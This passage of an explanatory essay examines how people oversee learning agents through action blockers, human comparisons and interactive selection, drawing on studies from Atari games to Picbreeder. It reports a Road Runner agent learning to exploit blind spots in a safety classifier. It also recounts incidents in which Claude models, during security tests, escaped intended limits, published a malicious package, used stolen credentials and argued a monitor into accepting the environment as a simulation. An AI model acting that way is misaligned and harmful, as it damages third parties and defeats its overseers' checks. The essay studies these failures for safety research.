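| At random | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Always the top-rated action | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| At random | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated action | 0 | 0 |

With only the randomness removed, the rate of attempted catastrophic actions went up. Freezing the network alone cut the rate to a quarter, and doing both eliminated the attempts. Forgetting is therefore the likely cause. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability the network assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3, which also suggests forgetting.

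The blocked agent also forgot, and attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. The attempts had no effect on the game because the classifier still blocked them. Freezing the network would be another solution, but the agent then couldn't learn anything else.

Relapses are harmless in Pong, but elsewhere a single trial can do real damage. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude language models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python programmers use to install software. The package stayed online for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity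 evaluations* (2026). Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to access a security company's database. A penalty after the run would not have undone any of this. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted its argument that the environment was a simulation.

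### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, gave the best-known objection to this kind of blocking in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in the field. If designers exclude the option that best serves an agent's goal, the next-best option may be the one most like it that the exclusion doesn't cover. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to administer heroin. When they add a penalty for heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official schedules, it starts looking for a new drug, and later it plans to pay people to administer heroin on its behalf.

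Yudkowsky expects this when an agent searches for whatever promotes its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list everything close to X, and there is no exact definition of what people value. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, designers could forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square does the same job.

The modified Pong is close to noughts and crosses. The forbidden zone is a strip of the screen, and the classifier blocked every attempt to enter it, even by new agents with different designs and by one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for going in.

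In Road Runner, a more complex game, the player runs from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed, among other things. Agents often discover that dying at the right moment on the first level lets them repeat part of it. This earns them more points than playing the second level, which takes a long time to master. A human player would never settle for this trick, and reliably blocking the actions that lead to death would prevent it.

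With an early version of the classifier, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the agent was using the old trick by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the coyote to kill it. That part of the screen looks different from the rest, which is presumably why the classifier failed to detect the danger there.

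The agent found the gap without understanding the classifier. It tried things at random, received a penalty for each death the classifier recognised, and earned extra points for deaths the classifier missed. Training therefore steered it towards the classifier's mistakes. The same pressure makes scores unreliable, and it acts on a filter whenever the reward favours something the filter is supposed to stop.

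Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the classifier, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Many of the failures had come from careless labels, so this result counts against the strongest form of the objection, that every patch just moves the problem somewhere else.

This is only a partial reply, though. At the lower rate, an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames, and one repair in one game is little evidence of what a longer or cleverer search would find. The researchers also had an advantage that many overseers lack, because anyone can count deaths in Road Runner without consulting the classifier. If the classifier's decisions had been their only record, they would have seen the reward rise and the number of blocked actions stay low, and might have concluded that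 the agent was learning to behave as intended.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose among strategies that people have actively approved, rather than among everything they haven't forbidden. Such a filter would probably have kept the agent from waiting in the corner, since nobody had approved that. It would also block good strategies just because they are unfamiliar. Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning rewards from human comparisons, agreed in a comment on the Arbital entry that maximising a goal while ruling out some bad solutions ad hoc looks doomed. But he saw this as a reason not to build systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal, and he doubted that sensible researchers would spend their time patching them. The Road Runner agent is a small example of such a system, since it maximised an explicit game score with exclusions added by hand.

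### A tactic that the block ruled out

In Space Invaders, a player can shoot a slit through the barriers and attack from behind it. The block made this impossible, but Saunders and colleagues measured no loss of performance. They explain in a footnote that their agents didn't appear to use the tactic anyway.

An experiment can show how much a filter hurts performance only if some agent finds the better strategy that the filter removes. If no agent, blocked or not, discovers the slit, the measured loss is zero, however much the tactic would help a player who can use it. Tests with weak agents will therefore tend to underestimate this loss, because weak agents find fewer of the strategies that a filter could remove.

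The overseer's reason for forbidding the shots also affects whether ruling out the slit counts as a loss. If the barriers had real value, giving up the tactic would be right. Here the researchers declared the barriers valuable only to have something to test.

### When blocking keeps the best action

Abel and colleagues worked out how much an overseer must know to block bad actions without ever blocking the best one. They call this action pruning. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays perfectly afterwards. The overseer has an estimate of it, $Q_H(s,a)$, that is never wrong by more than β for any action in any situation. The overseer then allows only the actions

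$$\{a : Q_H(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta\}$$

and blocks the rest. The best action always stays, because the overseer can underrate it by at most β and overrate any other action by at most β. It can therefore look at most 2β worse than the top-rated action. A bad action stays only if it also looks no more than 2β worse than the top, and after allowing for an error of β in each of the two estimates, its true value is at most 4β below the best.

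For example, if the estimates are accurate to within 10 points, the overseer should block only actions that look more than 20 points worse than the best-looking one. Every allowed action is then at most 40 points worse than the best. If the overseer underrates an unusual but excellent move by 50 points, the guarantee no longer holds, and the overseer may block that move permanently.

Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single action followed by perfect play. An agent that gives up a little at every step can lose far more in total.

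People who block actions on sight don't usually work this way. The overseers in Space Invaders blocked a type of shot regardless of the reward it might have brought, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy survived. The theorem better fits blocks that remove only pointless moves. In a simulated taxi task, Abel and colleagues stopped the agent from dropping its passenger anywhere except at the destination. Both algorithms they tried learned faster with this block, and one essentially solved the task after a few attempts.

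Another experiment used a simplified version of Pong, in which a program blocked the paddle from exceeding a speed limit. An agent that was free to speed, but received a large negative reward for doing so, had almost caught up with the blocked agent after 400,000 actions. Its total return over the whole period was still around five times worse. So a penalty can eventually teach a simple lesson fairly well, and in this game the block mainly spared the agent the low returns it would have received while learning.

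### How long someone has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophes that the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, the classifier needed 120 examples, and the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations:

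$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

Once the agent had learned to stay out of the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, they would have had to watch it continuously for about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples, and the resulting classifier would recognise only one strip of the screen. Blockers are therefore hardest to build for well-behaved agents, because these agents provide so few examples of what to block.

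Catastrophes that occur late in a game also increase the time a person must spend watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

The penalties also changed which situations the overseers saw. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the overseer had stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it risked no penalty. For many games it never went under the other two barriers, and gathering enough examples of shots at those would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers solved this by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

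Long hours of watching also make people less attentive. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one approval request that contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than with their own files, but the size of the drop should still concern anyone who relies on a person to watch for hours.

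Learned blockers still make mistakes. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and wrongly passed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. When the classifier blocks an action, the system instructs the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system refers the matter to a person or stops. These measures directly address the nearest-unblocked problem, although the instruction helps only if the agent follows it.

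These figures come from agents that people use after training. If a blocker operates during training, the agent can learn to get past it, as in Road Runner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when the company added a similar classifier to its riskier training environments, it changed the design to avoid rewarding the model for evasion.

### Watching only when it matters

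Saunders and colleagues suggested that an overseer could save time by watching only when the agent is in unfamiliar territory. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved a theorem based on a version of this idea. They start from a problem they call Heaven or Hell, in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it tries one to find out, it may be stuck with low reward. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the more general point that trial and error works only on the assumption that catastrophe is impossible.

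Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that acts alone in situations that resemble earlier ones and otherwise asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. They proved that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both shrink towards zero over time. The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are and that what it learns in one situation applies approximately in similar ones.

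The guarantee can be slow to take effect. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. The theorem also measures the shortfall against the mentor, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a strategy the mentor would never use. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier result by Kosoy in which the agent does reach the best possible reward in the long run, provided that the number of situations is finite and the mentor takes only safe actions, with some chance of taking the best one.

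People often take over the controls to correct a learning robot, but researchers have found that this help can go on too long. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested automatic corrections that continued throughout training, and performance peaked at about 19,500 steps and then declined. The robot came to rely on the corrections, and the system sometimes mistook small movements for a lack of progress and interfered needlessly. Stopping the corrections partway through training gave better results.

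Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a second system to decide when a robot arm needs help, and regularly made the robot work alone. Otherwise, the system could keep choosing a reliable helper and never detect that the robot had improved. Across five real tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the robot succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a method in which a person made the corrections. The rate of human intervention fell from 54% to 0.77%, mostly because automatic controllers gave the help instead. Corrections like these can end once the robot has learned the skill, whereas the Pong blocker had to stay because the agent kept forgetting what it guarded against.

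People's corrections are also often worse than what the robot eventually learns. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm. They tended to step in when progress had stalled rather than after a single bad action. In the situations where they stepped in, the fully trained policy generally chose different actions, with higher estimated value. Often both methods worked, and the person just had a different one in mind, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

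A robot that treats every correction as the right answer can end up with two conflicting methods. Teegavarapu and colleagues give corrected actions a bonus, which steers the robot's exploration towards them without forcing it to copy them. They keep the bonus from spreading to the moments before a correction, because otherwise the robot would learn to repeat whatever made the person step in. In simulation and on real robots, this raised success by 10 to 50% over competing approaches. The bonus is a score, but its influence fades as people intervene less, and the task reward then determines which method the robot keeps.

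## People who choose where a robot explores next

In Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), the soft filter of Torne and colleagues, people can also steer a robot's exploration by occasionally comparing situations it has already reached. They don't need to block the robot's actions or watch it move.

### One round of the method

Someone first gives the robot a goal, such as a kitchen with the microwave and two cabinets open. Training then repeats these steps:

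1. The robot picks one of the situations it has reached so far, favouring those it estimates to be near the goal.
2. It tries to get back there using its current policy. It stops when it arrives, runs out of time or gets stuck.
3. From there it takes random actions for a fixed number of steps, which may lead somewhere new.
4. It adds the attempt to its records and trains its policy on them.
5. From time to time, people look at pictures of two recorded situations and pick the one closer to the goal, and a neural network updates its estimates of how far each situation is from the goal.

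The training in step 4 uses a technique called hindsight relabelling. If the robot set out for the microwave but ended up at the sink, the attempt is still a good example of how to reach the sink. Training therefore takes every pair of moments in an attempt, treats the situation at the later moment as the goal, and teaches the policy to take the action the robot took at the earlier one. An attempt of 100 steps yields about 5,000 such examples, none of which depends on a human answer.

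An agent that relies on hindsight relabelling alone explores badly. Torne and colleagues show this on a simulated floor with nine rooms, where the agent starts in the middle room and must reach the one above it. The agent learned to reach places in the bottom rooms, but this didn't teach it how to get around the walls to the top, and it kept walking into a wall. Another agent, which always returned to the places it had visited least, found the target room only after exploring the whole floor. An agent given guidance on direction got there much sooner.

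### From comparisons to a choice

The formula that Christiano and colleagues used to turn choices between clips into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Torne and colleagues use it for distances. If $d(s,g)$ is the estimated distance from situation $s$ to the goal $g$, then

$$P(s_1 \text{ judged closer}) = \frac{e^{-d(s_1,g)}}{e^{-d(s_1,g)} + e^{-d(s_2,g)}}$$

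(Their paper prints this formula with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit its description of the output as a distance.)

The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two distances. If the difference is 2, people should pick the nearer situation 88% of the time, and if it is 0, they should split evenly. Training works in reverse, so if 88 out of 100 answers favour one situation, the network learns to place it about 2 units nearer. The units therefore measure how strongly the answers agree, not physical distance.

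The robot then chooses where to return according to

$$P(\text{return to } s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(s,g)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha d(s',g)}}$$

where the sum covers every situation it has visited. The number α, which Torne and colleagues call a temperature, sets how far the robot trusts the estimates. Suppose it has visited three situations, A, B and C, with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4.

| α | Returns to A | Returns to B | Returns to C | Average wait for a return to C |
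| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3 rounds |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 3.5% | 28 rounds |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.01% | 8,500 rounds |

When α is 1, the robot copies people's odds. A gap of 3 between A and C means people prefer A about 20 times as often as C, so the robot returns to A about 20 times as often. When α is 3, the robot cubes those odds to about 8,100 to 1.

### What wrong answers can do

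A high α saves time if the estimates are right. Torne and colleagues claim that if the estimates are wrong, the robot still learns the best policy, only more slowly. This claim depends on defining success as reaching the goal, because human answers can't change whether the robot got there. If the robot instead trained on the answers as a reward, it could get stuck wherever they were wrong because, as Torne put it in MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, "the agent would take the reward function too seriously".

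Torne and colleagues don't prove that the policy converges. A proof would need at least a guarantee that the robot keeps returning to every situation it has visited, and that random actions can lead from there to the next part of the route. The robot must also be able to start over after each attempt. A robot moving socks can do this if something pulls the socks back to their corner, but a robot that can break what it handles can't.

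Even if all this holds, convergence can take too long to be useful. Suppose the only route to the goal leads through C, and people steer the robot away because C looks like a detour. When α is 3, the robot returns to C about once in 8,500 rounds. If random exploration from C finds the way forward one time in ten, the robot needs about 85,000 rounds to get past C. MIT News published photographs of a real robot learning to draw over 4,000 steps, or about 330 attempts of 12 steps each. In that many rounds, the robot would have only a 4% chance of returning to C, so the soft filter would work almost like a hard one. That chance also falls over time, because each new situation the robot discovers near A makes it less likely to choose C.

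Mistakes do this much damage only when people make the same ones. People who guess give conflicting answers, so the model places the two situations at similar distances from the goal and the robot explores both. But when people share a misconception, their answers agree and the model becomes confident in the wrong answer. This is more likely when the route to the goal includes a detour. In one simulated task, the agent starts in the bottom right of four rooms and must reach the top right, but it can only get there through the two rooms on the left. People judging by straight-line distance would want it to wait against the wall beneath the goal.

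Torne and colleagues also describe the learned policy as unbiased, meaning that errors in the human answers don't carry over into it. This is true of the goal but less clearly of the route, because the policy learns from the robot's recorded routes, which people's answers influence. If people lead the robot to the goal by a roundabout route, it may never collect examples of the short one.

### Guidance against reward in six simulated tasks

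Torne and colleagues compared several methods on six simulated tasks. A program gave the answers, using a distance function the researchers wrote for each task. The table shows the agents' final distance from the goal, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own units.

| Task | Answers guide exploration (HuGE) | Answers become the reward | The distance function itself is the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
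| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Opening three things in a kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks in order | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a castle from four blocks | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

Agents that used people's answers to guide exploration did better on every task than agents that used them as a reward. But the agents trained on a reward also had a different learning algorithm and a smaller network, so how the agents used the answers may account for only part of the gap.

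The agents in the last column received the distance function directly, so noisy answers could not mislead them, but they still made almost no progress on stacking or the castle. The function was too crude for their algorithm to maximise, yet answers based on it were good enough to show the robot where to explore. This is the best evidence in the paper for separating guidance from reward. In the large maze, however, the agents that maximised the function did slightly better than the guided ones.

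### Noisy and missing answers

In the four-room task, Torne and colleagues added random noise to the distances the program used to choose its answers. Noisier answers slowed learning, but the agent still reached the goal. At one setting, the noise was 1, while the distance from start to goal was only about 1.6. If this means each distance had its own noise with a standard deviation of 1, the program would misjudge which of two situations one room apart was closer to the goal about 36% of the time. The resulting estimate had three peaks, only one of which was at the goal, and the agent explored around all three.

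Noise like this is the easy case, because it makes answers disagree while most still guide the robot the right way. Torne and colleagues did not test answers that consistently guide it away from the only route, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of shared misconceptions.

The agent also succeeded without some of the answers. It still reached the final room when the distance estimates stopped updating as it entered an earlier room, though this took much longer. It succeeded too when the program answered only if two situations differed by at least a given distance.

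Estimating distances also took fewer human answers than sending the agent directly to the situation a person had picked. It took 40% fewer when the person answered every 15 or 100 attempts, and 59% fewer when they answered every 500. At that lowest rate, the direct method failed in three of four runs. The estimates can also rank situations that nobody has compared, so exploration can continue while people are away.

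### A crowd and two real robot tasks

For the simulated kitchen, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers. They were acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, and on average each took less than two minutes to give 30 answers. The robot did better with their answers than with the program's, perhaps because people noticed progress that the simple distance function missed. It also did better with their answers than with 1,670 answers from four people. Torne and colleagues take this as a sign that a wider variety of annotators does no harm, but the larger group also gave 60% more answers.

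A real robot arm learned from camera images to pick up and place socks, and to draw the letter U on an erasable board. The sock task took 130 answers and 20 to 30 hours (the paper gives both figures), and the drawing took 150 answers and about six hours. According to Torne and colleagues, each task had a single annotator, although MIT News reported that the crowd's answers trained these robots. The robot started with five imperfect demonstrations per task, because learning from scratch would have taken too long.

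Random exploration was hard to use for drawing because a stray stroke stays on the board, so one wrong action spoils the rest of the attempt. The researchers therefore allowed only a few random steps at a time. A reward function for a good letter U is hard to write, so two people graded the results from 0 to 10, but the robot didn't train on their grades.

These experiments show that a few hours of occasional attention can be enough to guide a robot's exploration, but they don't test whether people would notice bad solutions. The annotators saw two still images and said only which was nearer the goal. A cabinet yanked open might have looked the same as one opened gently. An annotator who did notice could have objected only by rating a useful situation as farther from the goal.

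The method also reduces novelty on purpose. On the nine-room floor, the guided agent saved time by leaving rooms unexplored. The lost novelty matters little when the goal is fixed and the guidance is good, but it matters more when nobody has a goal yet, as when people choose which computer-generated pictures to breed.

### The same approval as reward and as a nudge

An older set of experiments is a cleaner comparison, because the learning algorithm stayed the same and only the use of the feedback changed. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) started with positive and negative feedback from human trainers who watched an agent. A model, Ĥ(s,a), learned to predict how much a trainer would approve of action $a$ in situation $s$. Knox and Stone then tried eight ways of passing this model to a second agent, which also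 received the task's own reward. The task was mountain car, in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested four of the eight methods and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Here $R$ is the task reward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will earn after taking action $a$ in situation $s$.

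| Method | What the approval model changes |
| --- | --- |
| Reward shaping | The agent learns from R + βĤ instead of R |
| Q augmentation | The agent uses Q + βĤ both to choose actions and to update its estimates |
| Action biasing | The agent uses Q + βĤ only to choose actions |
| Control sharing | With probability β, the agent takes the action that Ĥ rates highest |

Reward shaping uses approval as a score. Action biasing and control sharing use it as a soft filter on what the agent tries, and Q augmentation does some of each.

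Suppose the agent estimates that action $a$ is worth 3 and action $b$ is worth 5, but the trainer prefers $a$, so Ĥ is +1 for $a$ and −1 for $b$. Under action biasing with β equal to 2, the totals are 5 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, so the agent tries $a$. Its estimate for $a$ still depends only on the task reward. If $a$ turns out to be worth 8, the agent learns this and keeps choosing it. If $a$ is worth only 3, the agent goes back to $b$ once β falls below 1. In the 2010 experiments, the influence of the approval model shrank by 2% after each attempt. At that rate, β would take 35 attempts to fall below 1. Under reward shaping, the agent adds the approval to the reward itself, so its estimates mix the two and it has to correct them as β shrinks.

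Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks. Agents that used them beat both an agent without human help and an agent that only followed the approval model, over the whole run and at its end. Reward shaping helped in mountain car but made no significant difference to pole balancing, even at the best value of β. Q augmentation was in between on pole balancing. Knox and Stone conclude that a method worked better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it affected the agent's updates. But both tasks were small, and the approval models came from two trainers for the car and one of the researchers for the pole.

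Knox and Stone describe human feedback as rich but flawed, and task reward as poor in information but flawless. The reward is flawless by definition because it determines which behaviour is best in their setting. They therefore require human influence to fade, so that the best policies stay the same. If the reward is wrong, however, fading removes the only correction, and the agent can still settle on a plan like the harmful C in the opening example. Guidance that fades can help an agent learn faster, but it gives no lasting protection against reward hacking.

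In a user study, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people used the reward signal both to judge what a simulated robot had done and to guide what it should do next. An agent that treats every signal as a judgment of its last action will therefore sometimes credit the wrong action. When they changed the robot so that it could also take guidance, it learned significantly better on several measures in a second study.

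### Recent methods that put preferences back into the reward

Some recent methods use preferences to guide exploration but also train the agent on them. In LOPE, a method that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, introduced, an annotator compares whole attempts and the agent keeps the eight best. Each policy update has two parts. One increases the task reward, and the other moves the policy towards visiting the same situations as the preferred attempts. The distance between an attempt τ and a preferred attempt υ is

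$$d(\tau,\upsilon) = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,u)] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are random situations from τ, $u$ and $u'$ are random situations from υ, and $k$ measures how similar two situations are. The distance is zero if both attempts spent their time in the same places.

Wang and colleagues present LOPE as a way to avoid learning a reward function from preferences, but they also show that its guidance part amounts to training on an additional reward for staying close to the preferred attempts. The preference is therefore partly a score, in the sense that the agent trains to increase it.

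Programmed rules, not people, supplied the preferences. In a maze of 26 by 36 squares, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure, which gave the only reward. The rules favoured attempts that reached these stages in fewer steps, so they already contained much of the solution. The agent never found the treasure without the guidance part. It still found it without the task-reward part, but learned slowly.

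LOPE's theoretical guarantee assumes that the preferred attempts come from a better policy than the agent's current one, and wrong feedback can undermine that assumption. Wang and colleagues tested LOPE in the maze with 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the preferences mislabelled, and it performed best when none were.

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, train on preferences twice. They learn a reward $\hat{r}$ from comparisons of clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, and add an exploration bonus:

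$$r_{\text{total}} = \hat{r} + \beta_t\, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

The bonus is the ratio of how common a robot position is in the preference data to how common it is in the robot's own experience, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Positions that people favour but the robot has rarely visited get the largest bonus. The bonus's weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training, so its influence fades while the learned reward remains.

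A program again gave the answers, this time based on the simulator's reward. On six simulated tasks, such as opening a door, robots using SENIOR succeeded 97% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the same underlying method without it. The bonus accounts for only part of this gain, because SENIOR also selects clips with clear and different movements, which are easier to compare. With a rival bonus for visiting places where the learned reward is uncertain, the same method succeeded 70% of the time. In a lock task, robots with SENIOR's bonus explored mainly around the lock, while those with the uncertainty bonus showed no clear preference for that area.

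Ni and colleagues also took the best policy each method had produced in simulation and ran it on a real robot arm, 20 times per task. The SENIOR policy opened a door in 85% of trials and closed a box in 60%, while policies from the other methods succeeded in at most 55% and 35%.

Wrong answers hurt performance much more visibly here than in the experiments with HuGE. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, performance dropped sharply, even though they ran this test without the exploration bonus. One would expect this if the robot trains on the mistakes, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because noise in the distances mostly reverses close comparisons, whereas wrong labels can also reverse comparisons with an obvious answer. A fair test would give the same learning algorithm the same wrong answers, once as guidance and once as reward, but neither group ran one.

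## People who choose which pictures to breed

In each of the previous experiments, people steered robots towards a goal. Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2007 until about 2016, had no goal. Visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and other visitors bred more from the results.

### How the breeding worked

Each picture comes from its own small neural network. The network takes the position of a point, given by its coordinates $x$ and $y$ and its distance $d$ from the centre, and outputs the point's colour:

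$$(\text{hue}, \text{saturation}, \text{brightness}) = f(x, y, d)$$

Running the network on every point draws the whole picture. The network combines simple functions, such as sines, which repeat, and Gaussians, which are bell-shaped and symmetric around zero. If an early part of the network computes a Gaussian of $x$, anything that depends on $x$ only through that Gaussian has mirror-image left and right halves.

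In *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), a visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more. The program then made 15 new pictures by mutating the networks that generated the chosen ones, and the visitor picked again. The networks started small. Mutations changed the strengths of their connections, called weights, and sometimes added a connection or a function, so the networks grew. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and anyone could then continue breeding from them.

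By August 2010, visitors had published more than 7,500 pictures. The average picture had been through 151 generations, 20 in its own session and the rest in the work of earlier visitors. About 88% of the pictures descended from another published picture.

Picbreeder only partly fits the distinction between a filter and a score. Visitors' picks determined which pictures the search built on next, but there was no separate task reward for judging which result was best. Within a session, the pictures evolved towards whatever that visitor liked, much as they would under a score. Across the site there was no single judgement to maximise, because the next visitor might want something else. The filter was also stricter within a session than across the site, because a picture that a visitor passed over usually left no descendants, while every published picture stayed available.

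### From a crescent to a skull

One of the site's best-known pictures is a grey skull, which took 74 generations to breed. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) traces its ancestors, which include pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and a picture resembling a face with eyes and a mouth came before any that looked like a skull. According to Woolley and Stanley, the visitors who picked these ancestors liked them for their own sake and weren't looking for a skull.

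High ratings were a poor guide to which pictures would lead to other highly rated ones. Secretan and colleagues counted 763 top-rated pictures, each with at least three ratings and an average of 3 or more. These had 0.37 top-rated children on average, so only about 280 of the 763 can have had a top-rated parent. If the site had let people continue only from top-rated pictures, it would have lost the other 480 or so. Many of their parents may have been overlooked rather than disliked, since the average picture received only 1.4 ratings. Still, top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated children as the average picture, so ratings were useful for drawing attention to promising pictures.

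### Breeding towards a finished picture

Woolley and Stanley then took six pictures from the site and ran the same breeding algorithm, but replaced the visitors with a program that scored candidates by how closely they resembled the finished picture. The program compared the brightness of each point and the differences between neighbouring points. Each run had 150 candidates per generation instead of 15, and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

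| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the original | Connections when re-evolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

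(Woolley and Stanley equate their threshold for success with an average error of 5.75%, which fits their formula only without its final squaring. With the squaring, an error of about 14% would pass, which would make the failures even more striking.)

The algorithm could draw these pictures, since it had done so before. The score could also guide a search. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network layout for the simple pattern, leaving only five weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. It isn't clear that more searching would have helped, since a full run already evaluated 4.5 million pictures, while the whole site had shown its visitors roughly two million by 2010.

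Their explanation is that the steps leading to a picture often don't resemble it. The eye picture's ancestors look nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations. A program that selects for resemblance discards them, and a more accurate measure of resemblance would rate them even lower. The program selects candidates that already match part of the target, then adds structure to fix the remaining parts one at a time. This would also explain why the successful networks for the two easiest pictures had about four times as many connections as the originals.

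### How far the argument reaches

Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after people had found them. On Picbreeder, any picture that someone wanted to publish counted as a success, while each run of the program had to reach one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley note that visitors who arrived with a specific picture in mind often found the site frustrating, and that breeding the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person. The experiment therefore shows that resemblance to the target can be a bad guide, and that people without a target can find things that a direct search would miss, but not that human taste is a better way to reach a given target.

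The failure also depends on the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the finished skull almost perfectly by training networks directly on it with gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error. They first had to convert the network to a standard layered layout, because three attempts with the original layout got stuck. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which evolution came closer to Picbreeder's pictures when it kept a varied collection of candidates. Scoring the outcome can therefore work, but an evolutionary search has to keep some candidates that don't score well yet.

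Pictures are also an easy domain for this kind of selection. A half-finished picture can be attractive and does no harm, and the viewer can see everything its network does. Someone judging a half-trained robot sees its behaviour in only a few situations, and an early version that will later lead to a good one may just look broken. Woolley and Stanley suggest, without testing it, that their argument extends to robots. They ask whether the best way to get a robot that balances a pole is really to keep selecting robots that balance it slightly better each time.

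The best evidence from outside pictures comes from novelty search, the method of Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*. It ignores the goal and favours candidates that behave differently from those already found. *NOVELEAT*, a paper that combines novelty search with objectives, gives the usual measure:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

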